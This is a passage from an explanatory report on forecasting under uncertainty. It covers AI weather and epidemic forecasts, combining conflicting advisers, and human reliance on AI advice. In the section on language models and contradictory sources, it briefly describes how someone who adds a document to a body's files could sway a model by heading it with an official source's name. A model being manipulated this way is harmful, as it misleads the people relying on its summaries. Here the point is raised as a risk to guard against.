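Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that AI did better for both heat and cold. Its advantage for wind was smaller when storms exceeded the old record by more. When they re-examined older forecasts that gave a single figure, the ranking of the models could reverse depending on which dataset they used as the true weather.

These papers provide good evidence that AI can forecast local records. But a record for one place and month may be an ordinary day somewhere else, so the models could have succeeded by applying patterns learned from other places (translocation). The results don't show that AI could forecast a heatwave hotter than any on Earth so far.

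Cyclone forecasts have improved too. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that an AI system called FGN predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based system did in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, though it still tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes a model that also learned from a worldwide database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of track, strength and size were about as accurate as those that leading models made a day or more closer to the event. Both systems trained on data that included strong cyclones, so these results don't contradict the 2025 experiment.

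### Growth that may suddenly stop

An epidemic that doubles every week can't do so for long, because people take precautions or the virus runs out of people to infect. Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models made worse long-range forecasts of series that grow like this. Each model forecast a future value by giving five numbers. It gave the value a 10% chance of falling below the lowest number and a 90% chance of falling below the highest.

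To score the ranges, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. A forecast of weekly cases implies a probability that the number will be no higher than 1,000, and likewise for every other threshold. The CRPS works out the Brier score at each threshold and adds them all up:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Here y is the actual number, and F(z) is the forecast probability that the number is no higher than z. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if y is no higher than z, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

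A single yes-or-no question can miss most of what the CRPS measures. Suppose Alice and Bob both see a 70% chance that cases will fall to 500 a week, but Alice thinks they will otherwise reach 2,000 and Bob thinks they will otherwise reach 100,000. Asked whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, both say 30%, so if cases fall to 500, both get a Brier score of 0.09. But Alice's CRPS is 0.09 × 1,500 = 135, and Bob's is 0.09 × 99,500 = 8,955. The difference between their forecasts would matter a great deal to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

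Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, and compared this ranking with their accuracy. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less accurate.

| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv games, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Freeciv games, longest horizon | −0.42 |
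| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Modern US influenza | +0.14 |

The effect first appeared in Freeciv, the strategy game described in the previous section. To find its cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew faster and faster until a public-health measure cut transmission. They gave the models the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did better on control series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, so a sudden drop alone doesn't cause the problem. In the epidemics, they detected the accelerating growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their forecast ranges but hardly moved the bottom.

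The measles data are the best real-world test because they include every US state-level season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records, 1,339 in total, whether or not the outbreak was severe. Correlations were also negative for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those cases because the growth trend was known to have broken. Influenza, which rises less explosively than the worst measles outbreaks, showed no clear correlation in either modern or historical data, so using disease data is not enough by itself to produce a negative correlation.

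Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. Giving them the country and start date raised the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. One sentence saying that the series described a communicable disease raised the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models in that test.

Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. Yet when four of the models were asked directly what had been happening in each economy, they correctly described the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. When forecasting prices in 1980s Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

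### What the capability study supports

The scoring rule can reverse the result even when the forecasts are identical. For Freeciv quantities that often fall, such as a civilisation's treasury, the correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy was −0.51 under the CRPS. It was +0.50 when Merrill and colleagues turned the same ranges into yes-or-no forecasts of whether the value would be above its median. The more capable models were better at judging whether a value would be high, but their highest estimates could be far too high. ForecastBench uses yes-or-no questions, so AI's parity with superforecasters there is little evidence of how well it forecasts ranges of values.

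Whether the more capable models were really worse also depends on which errors matter. Most ranges for measles were too low. At 16 weeks, the actual number fell below the models' 90th percentile only 21% of the time, instead of the expected 90%. The more capable models came closer to 90% because they allowed for larger outbreaks. They scored worse on the CRPS because they also allowed for huge outbreaks in ordinary seasons, and a few very large overestimates can outweigh many good forecasts. A health service that fears running out of beds might still prefer the more capable model, if someone who knows the size of the population checks its highest estimates.

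The study covered 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, all of them now behind the best. The researchers set the models' reasoning to the minimum for the simulations and the real-world series, but this does not seem to explain the failure. In Freeciv, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned before answering, though with so few models this could still be chance. The researchers also reran three leading models on some of the measles data with much more reasoning, and their long-range scores hardly changed.

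In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1, greater size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant each made the errors worse. In the larger version, the assistant training increased the error at least tenfold in 63% of the simulated epidemics. These results don't establish that today's models have the same problem, especially when used in systems that look up information about what they are forecasting. Anyone using them to forecast an epidemic or a price boom should test for it.

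### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One of those results was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

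These forecasters overestimated carbon removal, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

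In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven mathematical problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was "thrilled" that it was solved, according to Quanta Magazine.

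On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had used several programs to check all 17 million lines of the proof.

Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and the surprises about AI aren't independent, because the same progress drives all of them. Superforecasters gave the results on the four earlier tests probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. If one surge in ability could produce them all, that chance might be as high as 2.3%. On this reading, the four results reflect one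 large mistake, and forecasters may do better in future.

But the forecasters of summer 2026 already knew about the Olympiad result and the other surprises. One mistake in 2022 can explain why that year's forecasts were too low, but not why a new forecast made only months before the event was also too low.

Alternatively, the base rates that good forecasters usually rely on may fail in this field. By summer 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, a base rate of about 4% per year. That is close to the forecasters' 5%, though they may have reached it differently. The base rate is a poor guide to 2026 because, for nearly all of those years, only people could make serious attempts.

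Forecasters have done better when they had a trend to extend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025, but that they underestimated growth in AI revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

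This record fits the base-rate reading better, but only a narrower version of it. Counting how often something has happened seems to be a bad way to forecast AI's first successes, while trends in measured ability have been more useful. The evidence is thin, partly because people remember the most dramatic failures.

Some of those failures also depend on how the question was worded. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected the Riemann proof in 2035. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a similar median date, December 2035, for any Millennium Problem. But only 17 people had answered, and the question required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge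 guided Claude part of the way, so the Riemann proof might not count.

Extending the trend isn't a safe rule either, since the language models made their errors on epidemics and hyperinflation by doing that. A forecaster can't tell from the shape of the curve whether growth will continue, and has to know what sustains it and what could stop it. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the AI then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the implications.

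People can also call a question out-of-distribution because they dislike the answer. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that this was "a bad look". A council can guard against this by writing down, before it sees a forecast, which past cases it considers similar and which differences would lead it to set the forecast aside.

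## How to decide when evidence and advisers conflict

Forecasters often disagree. Suppose a riverside town asks two advisers how likely severe flooding is over the next 20 years. Ruth says 80% and Omar says 30%. The town can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall with foundations strong enough to extend later. The table shows the combined cost of construction and flood damage for each option.

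| Option | Cost in mild conditions | Cost in severe conditions | Expected cost if Ruth is right | Expected cost if Omar is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 100 | 82 | 37 |
| High wall | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Extendable wall | 25 | 70 | 61 | 38.5 |

If p is the chance of severe flooding, the expected cost is 10 + 90p for the low wall, 60 for the high wall and 25 + 45p for the extendable wall. The low wall is cheapest when p is below 1/3, the high wall when p is above 7/9 (about 78%), and the extendable wall in between. Ruth and Omar agree on every cost but disagree about p, so Ruth recommends the high wall and Omar the low one.

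But by their own figures, Ruth and Omar should both find the extendable wall nearly as good as the wall they favor. It costs 1 more than the high wall if Ruth is right, and 1.5 more than the low wall if Omar is. Following the wrong adviser would cost the town 22 or 23 more than the best choice.

### Conflict and vagueness

In *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, Smithson (2015) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, ambiguity and conflict. Ambiguity is psychologists' term for vagueness, which can occur in a single message, as when an expert says the chance of a bushfire is somewhere between 20% and 50%. Conflict requires at least two messages, such as one expert putting the chance above 50% and another putting it below. If Ruth and Omar had both said "somewhere between 30% and 80%", they would have been vague but in agreement.

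*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies comparing people's reactions to conflicting messages and to vague ones that carried equivalent information. People generally preferred the vague messages and considered conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspect the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one, while vague sources that agree leave them only with the uncertainty.

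The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad, such as a flood. They even tended to prefer conflicting sources when a bad outcome was very likely or a good one very unlikely, perhaps because one of them still offered some hope.

Whether people avoid conflicting information also depends on how they compare their options. In the experiment reported in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants who chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one treated vague and conflicting information alike. But when they chose between a vague lottery and an otherwise identical conflicting one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one.

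Because of conflict aversion, Ruth and Omar would seem more credible if they issued a joint statement that the chance is between 30% and 80%, which gives them a reason to do so. The council would probably read this as about 55%. Smithson reanalysed 8,665 responses from 24 countries about phrases such as "very likely" in climate reports, and found that people's best estimates were usually close to the midpoint of the range they gave. The council would never learn that neither adviser believed 55%, and it would have no reason to ask them why they disagreed.

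### How practitioners handle conflicting cues

The recognition-primed model describes what experienced people do once they recognise a situation, but conflicting cues can prevent them from recognising it. For *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) asked 102 students at the Israeli military's staff college, most of them officers, to describe a decision they had made under uncertainty. In about a quarter of the 122 instances, the problem was information that could mean several things. In another quarter, two options seemed equally good.

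The officers coped in five ways:

- reducing the uncertainty by gathering information, asking for advice or following standard procedures (25%)
- preparing for things to go wrong (23%)
- filling gaps with assumptions that they would drop if new evidence contradicted them (22%)
- weighing pros and cons (19%)
- suppressing their doubts, for example by ignoring them or taking a gamble (11%)

The officers matched their method to the problem. Those who didn't understand the situation mostly tried to learn more, while those with two equally good options mostly weighed pros and cons. None of them put a number on the uncertainty. In five cases officers rejected the original options and came up with a new one, which may also be how the town arrived at the extendable wall.

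The study describes what officers remembered doing but doesn't measure whether it worked. The officers also wrote their accounts for a course, so they may have left out occasions when they ignored their doubts.

Klein's data-frame theory explains how people deal with conflicting cues. He introduced it with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, according to *Data-Frame Theory*, a page on his website. A frame is the story a person uses to explain the facts, and it affects which facts seem relevant. Suppose Omar thinks the river is safe, and then a gauge shows a record level. He can question his frame, compare it with another or replace it. He can also keep it and decide that the gauge is broken, which may be sensible or may be a way to explain away a correct reading.

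Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, tested whether experience helps when evidence conflicts. They gave 60 people notes about an Afghan governor who supported the government but had met adversaries of the US more than once. Among people with field experience in military information operations, 77% questioned the evidence against him, compared with 45% of laypeople. The experienced group was also more confident of understanding the situation, although the evidence was just as contradictory for them.

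In a second scenario, which had a known answer, Serb students in Kosovo had largely stopped taking a bus after US forces withdrew its armoured escort. Experienced people were several times more likely to ask why. Only three of the 60 participants suggested the real reason, which was that the students' mothers wouldn't let them ride, and experience made no difference to whether people suggested it. The participants couldn't get their questions answered, so the exercise may understate the value of asking questions.

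### Averaging forecasts and multiplying odds

The simplest way to combine the two forecasts is to average them, which gives 55%. This is right if the council thinks one adviser has the correct probability but can't tell which, because 80% and 30% are then equally likely to be correct.

Averaging also guarantees a Brier score no worse than the mean of the advisers' scores. If severe flooding occurs, Ruth scores 0.04 and Omar 0.49, for a mean of 0.265. The averaged forecast scores 0.2025, which is better by 0.0625. The improvement is the same if conditions stay mild. The average can still score worse than the better adviser, but to choose that adviser instead, the council would have to know in advance who it was.

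Multiplying the odds is right when the advisers have independent evidence. Suppose Ruth and Omar both started from an even chance, then Ruth studied rainfall upstream and Omar inspected the riverbanks. Each adviser's figure then measures the strength of that adviser's evidence. Ruth's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and Omar's 30% is odds of 3 to 7, so the combined odds are 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or 63%. This is further from 50% than the average of their figures, 55%, much like the combined forecasts of the Good Judgment Project.

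The extendable wall has the lowest expected cost at both 55% and 63%. If the council gives more weight to the adviser with the better record, it will still choose that wall unless Ruth gets more than about 96% of the weight or Omar more than about 93%.

However, the 63% depends on the starting point. Suppose that severe floods hit only 20% of similar towns in a 20-year period, and both advisers started from that figure. The initial odds of a flood were then 1 to 4. Ruth's evidence multiplied those odds by 16, which gave her 80%, and Omar's multiplied them by 12/7, which gave him 30%. Applying both multipliers gives odds of 1/4 × 16 × 12/7 ≈ 6.9 to 1, or a probability of 87%. This is higher than either forecast because Omar's evidence, like Ruth's, raised the risk above 20%. It is also high enough to justify the high wall.

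### When advisers share a source

Suppose Omar changes his mind and also says 80%. Multiplying the odds from an even start would give 94%. But if both advisers are just repeating the same river model, Omar's agreement adds no information and the chance is still 80%.

Shared sources also matter when advisers disagree. If Ruth and Omar have read the same material, they must be interpreting it differently, so averaging makes more sense than multiplying. If they are equally competent but Omar has seen everything Ruth has plus a new survey of the riverbed, the council should use his 30% and build the low wall.

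Most cases are somewhere in between. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight three agreeing reports from one source deserve when each is right 65% of the time. The weight depends on how correlated the reports' errors are. The last column of the table applies these weights to a starting probability of 50%.

| Correlation between errors | Value in independent reports | Resulting probability |
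|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

Three news articles copied from one press release count as one report. But if the journalists also did their own checking, counting the articles as one would discard that evidence. Before the council combines forecasts, it should ask the advisers what they relied on and how often they assumed flooding normally occurs.

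### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's counterexample

Ruth and Omar had to divide all their belief between severe and mild conditions. Dempster–Shafer theory also lets a source assign some belief to "I don't know".

Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' beliefs for every pair of claims, discards the pairs whose claims contradict each other, and scales the rest up to total 100%. Ruth and Omar agree on severe flooding with a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and on mild conditions with 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The other 62% falls on contradictory pairs, so scaling up gives severe flooding 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 63%. Starting from even odds and multiplying by each adviser's odds gives the same result.

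The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule for combining evidence can go badly wrong. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and scales this weight up to 1, so the tumour becomes certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

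Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of zero, so if both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only possibility left. When doctors disagree this sharply, it is sensible to doubt that both are reliable. If each doctor's belief is reduced by a tenth and that tenth goes to "I don't know", the rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and the tumour about 1%.

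Another solution is to treat the contradiction as uncertainty instead of discarding it. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) does this with unresolved disagreement between documents in an AI system that uses them to answer questions. If all the contradiction in Zadeh's example became uncertainty, 99.99% of the belief would go to "I don't know". The doctors would see the conflict, but they would still have to choose a treatment.

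### Rules that don't need an agreed probability

Some rules let the council choose without deciding how likely severe flooding is. The table compares three of them, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Option | Largest regret | Worst cost | Highest expected cost for a 30–80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 40 | 100 | 82 |
| High wall | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Extendable wall | 15 | 70 | 61 |

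Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option for the conditions that occur. The extendable wall costs 15 more than the low wall in mild conditions and 10 more than the high wall in severe ones, so its largest regret is 15. A council that follows the minimax regret rule, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, will choose the extendable wall.

One problem with this rule is that adding an option can change the choice even when the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the town could also buy out the riverside homes. The buyout would cost 90 in mild conditions but only 15 in severe ones, because the government would refund most of the money after a disaster. The largest regret would then be 80 for the buyout, 85 for the low wall, 55 for the extendable wall and 50 for the high wall, so the council would switch from the extendable wall to the high wall.

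Minimising the worst cost means choosing the high wall, which never costs more than 60. But that would be the choice even if the chance of severe flooding were one in a million. Fighter pilots are more selective about when they assume the worst, according to a study that Lipshitz and Strauss cite. They do so when they know that a threat exists but can't identify it, but when they can't confirm that a threat exists, they mostly assume it doesn't, because avoiding it would expose them to other, known threats.

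Maxmin expected utility, proposed by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, makes some use of the forecasts. For each option, the council works out the expected result under the least favourable probability it finds credible, then chooses the option for which that result is best. If every probability from 30% to 80% is credible, the council chooses the high wall, whose result is 60 against 61.

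The main objection to this rule is that it gives the most pessimistic forecast too much influence. Even if ten more advisers agreed with Omar, the council would still build the high wall. Ruth could also get the wall she wanted by exaggerating, since the extendable wall would have won if she had said 77%. Smithson describes a variant by the economists Gajdos and Vergnaud that moves conflicting forecasts towards each other before applying the rule. Moving Ruth's and Omar's forecasts by 2.5 points each, to 77.5% and 32.5%, is enough for the extendable wall to win. But somebody has to choose how far to move the forecasts, and in this case that choice determines which wall the council builds.

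### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, developed robust decision making, a method that starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan, test it again and show officials the remaining trade-offs.

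RAND researchers found that a Southern California water agency's plan would become expensive if three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change greatly reduced imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for these changes and prepare extra measures to use if they appeared.

For the flood wall, analysts would vary the costs as well as the chance of severe flooding. At any chance from 30% to 80%, the extendable wall's expected cost is at most 1.5 more than the best option's. But if the town is slow to extend it and severe conditions end up costing 90 instead of 70, its expected cost becomes 25 + 65p, and one of the other walls is then cheaper at every probability. The council should therefore focus more on whether it could pay for the extension and build it in time than on whether Ruth or Omar is right.

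Critics object that the results depend on which futures the analysts include and what they count as failure. If most of the simulated futures are dry, a low wall will look robust. And when a plan fails under certain conditions, somebody still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to justify paying for protection. Supporters can reply that this judgement is easier. With the original costs, the council only has to decide whether the chance of severe flooding is above 78% or below 33%, and people who disagree about the exact figure may agree on that. A good enough simulation can also cost more than a small town can afford.

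### How language models handle contradictory sources

A council could give all its reports to a language model and ask for a summary, but the model may favour claims that appear more often. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organisation. The models generally preferred information attributed to governments and newspapers over information attributed to individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all the models preferred it to the government's.

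Two social media users who agreed had a similar effect if each had a separate copy of the table. When the researchers listed both users above a single copy, the models still chose the government's table, so they were apparently reacting to the repeated text and not to the number of people who supported it. Telling them to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't solve the problem. Most models also seldom chose "can't be answered", even when nothing indicated which table was right. These models are old and had to answer without reasoning first, so current ones may do better.

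Preferring official sources also has risks. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms the source is genuine. Anyone who can add a document to the council's files could therefore make it more persuasive to the model by writing the river authority's name at the top.

Models can also leave out the disagreement. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three small or medium-sized models 100 contentious questions, with web pages that disagreed about the answers. They split each response into claims and checked every claim against every page. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. Asking for a balanced answer lowered this share by less than two percentage points, and a stronger version of the request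 raised it for one model. The measure may slightly overstate the problem, because a response that gives each side in its own sentence could still contain contradicted claims. But a council relying on a model's summary could easily miss that its sources disagreed.

Newer models can calculate almost perfectly how to weigh reports that share a source when given the numbers. Shao and colleagues tested this with 2,976 simple cases in which two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no question. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly their errors were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but one or two cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies of a report almost like three independent reports. When the prompt described the correlation only in words, such as "strong", the two best models gave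 the exact answer in 32% and 44% of cases, but that answer can't be calculated without the numbers.

Developers often tell models to count each source only once. Opus and Sol followed this instruction exactly, and their forecasts got worse whenever the reports contained some independent information. With fully independent reports, their expected Brier score worsened from 0.133 to 0.177. The same instruction nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were copies but made its forecasts worse when they were independent. A council can't assume that an instruction will help one model because it helped another. It could test the prompt with and without the instruction on old cases with known outcomes and compare the Brier scores.

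## Whether people can tell good machine advice from bad

A person with the final say can improve on a machine only by rejecting its advice mostly when that advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls this ability appropriate reliance. It distinguishes this from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is how often people take the advice. For example, a doctor may distrust a system and still have to use it. Someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends will usually be right but will miss all its mistakes.

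### Willingness to follow and ability to discriminate

The most informative cases are those in which a person answers first and the machine then disagrees. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. Over-reliance means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

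Suppose three officials each disagree with a machine on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the machine is right on 60 of them.

| Official | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Final answers right | Discrimination (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 58 | 0 | −1.28 |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 42 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Chloe | 75% | 25% | 75 | 1.35 | 0 |

Ana does better than Ben only because the machine is right more often than not. If it had been right on 40 questions, their scores would have been reversed. Neither can tell good advice from bad, while Chloe often can.

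The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how readily they report it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to machine advice with two formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that a person follows, and F is the share of wrong advice they follow. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(75%) is 0.67. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong, and a positive c means they are generally reluctant to take advice. An organisation can often change how willing people are to take advice by telling them to follow the machine more or less often, but it is harder to improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

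### Teams compared with the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

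The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 SD. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 SD worse than the AI alone. One research team used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

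The comparison with the better partner is demanding because researchers identify that partner after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose in advance. The negative average therefore doesn't mean that giving people AI advice did harm.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find new papers on generative AI and extract the results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The results from its October 2026 run, which covered 420 papers, were much the same. People with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone, but 0.35 SD worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. But the two sets of studies hardly overlap, so their similar results are good evidence that the problem didn't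 disappear when AI became more capable.

### How people waste good advice

Averages like these don't show whether people follow too much advice or too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues examined this in ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. For example, dermatologists judged skin lesions, and members of the public tried to spot deepfake videos or predict who would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time.

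People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people had a little ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were strongly reluctant to change their answers.

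Out of every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with people in 21 and wrongly disagreed in 13. People ended up with the right answer in about 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13. If they had always followed the AI when it disagreed, they would have been right in 21 of these 34 cases instead of about 17. People in these datasets lost accuracy more often by ignoring the AI than by following it, although critics of human oversight mostly worry that people will approve whatever the machine recommends.

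The 34% may be somewhat too low. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how many had changed their minds. They counted the adoption rate as zero for any case where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI. People can also be much less stubborn in other settings, such as the Kenyan clinics where staff often followed harmful AI advice.

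### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a method, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which people don't have to evaluate the machine's advice. A person and a machine first judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without the machine's advice.

In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people advice. The difference was 4.45 percentage points overall and ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points in individual datasets. In disagreements where the AI was right, the tie-breaker agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which advised people adopted the AI's answer.

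If people are right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases where the machine is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the first person, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the machine. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%, higher than either alone.

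For people who receive advice, the corresponding formula is

hm + h(1 − m)(1 − F) + (1 − h)mH.

In the ten datasets, people followed 34% of right advice (H) and 20% of wrong advice (F). At those rates, the same people and machine would reach only 75.4%. To match the tie-breaker method without following more wrong advice, people would have to follow 64% of right advice.

The tie-breaker method overrules the machine only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. If the machine is right 80% of the time, this improves accuracy only when each person is right more than two-thirds of the time. At exactly two-thirds, each person's odds of being right are 2 to 1, so two who agree have combined odds of 4 to 1, the same as the machine's. If people are right only 51% of the time, the method's accuracy is 66%, compared with 80% for the machine alone.

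People and machines often find the same cases difficult, so their errors aren't independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. On cases where the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people who had no AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right much more often than wrong, and in those cases the method was about 10 points more accurate than advised people. If those gaps stayed the same, the method would lose its advantage over advice once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. An organisation using it therefore needs to notice if changing conditions make the AI less accurate.

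The averages also suggest that tie-breakers settled about 21 of every 34 disagreements correctly, no more than if they had always sided with the AI. The method beat the AI alone in some datasets but not in others. There is good evidence that it works better than advice, but an organisation that cares only about accuracy should also test the AI on its own.

The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital could keep costs down by having junior doctors judge first and using senior doctors only as tie-breakers. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, giving the least accurate third of people a tie-breaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy 17 points above what they achieved with advice. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, people at every level did slightly worse than with advice. An organisation that already uses several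 people per case could save work. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the method can be up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues simulated the method by combining answers that people had given on their own, so nobody in these datasets served as a tie-breaker. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and a machine disagree might take more care, or might try to guess which answer came from the machine.

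### What explanations and richer displays change

Designers often try to improve people's judgement of advice by showing more of how the machine reached it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars. Everyone saw its overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the specifications, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

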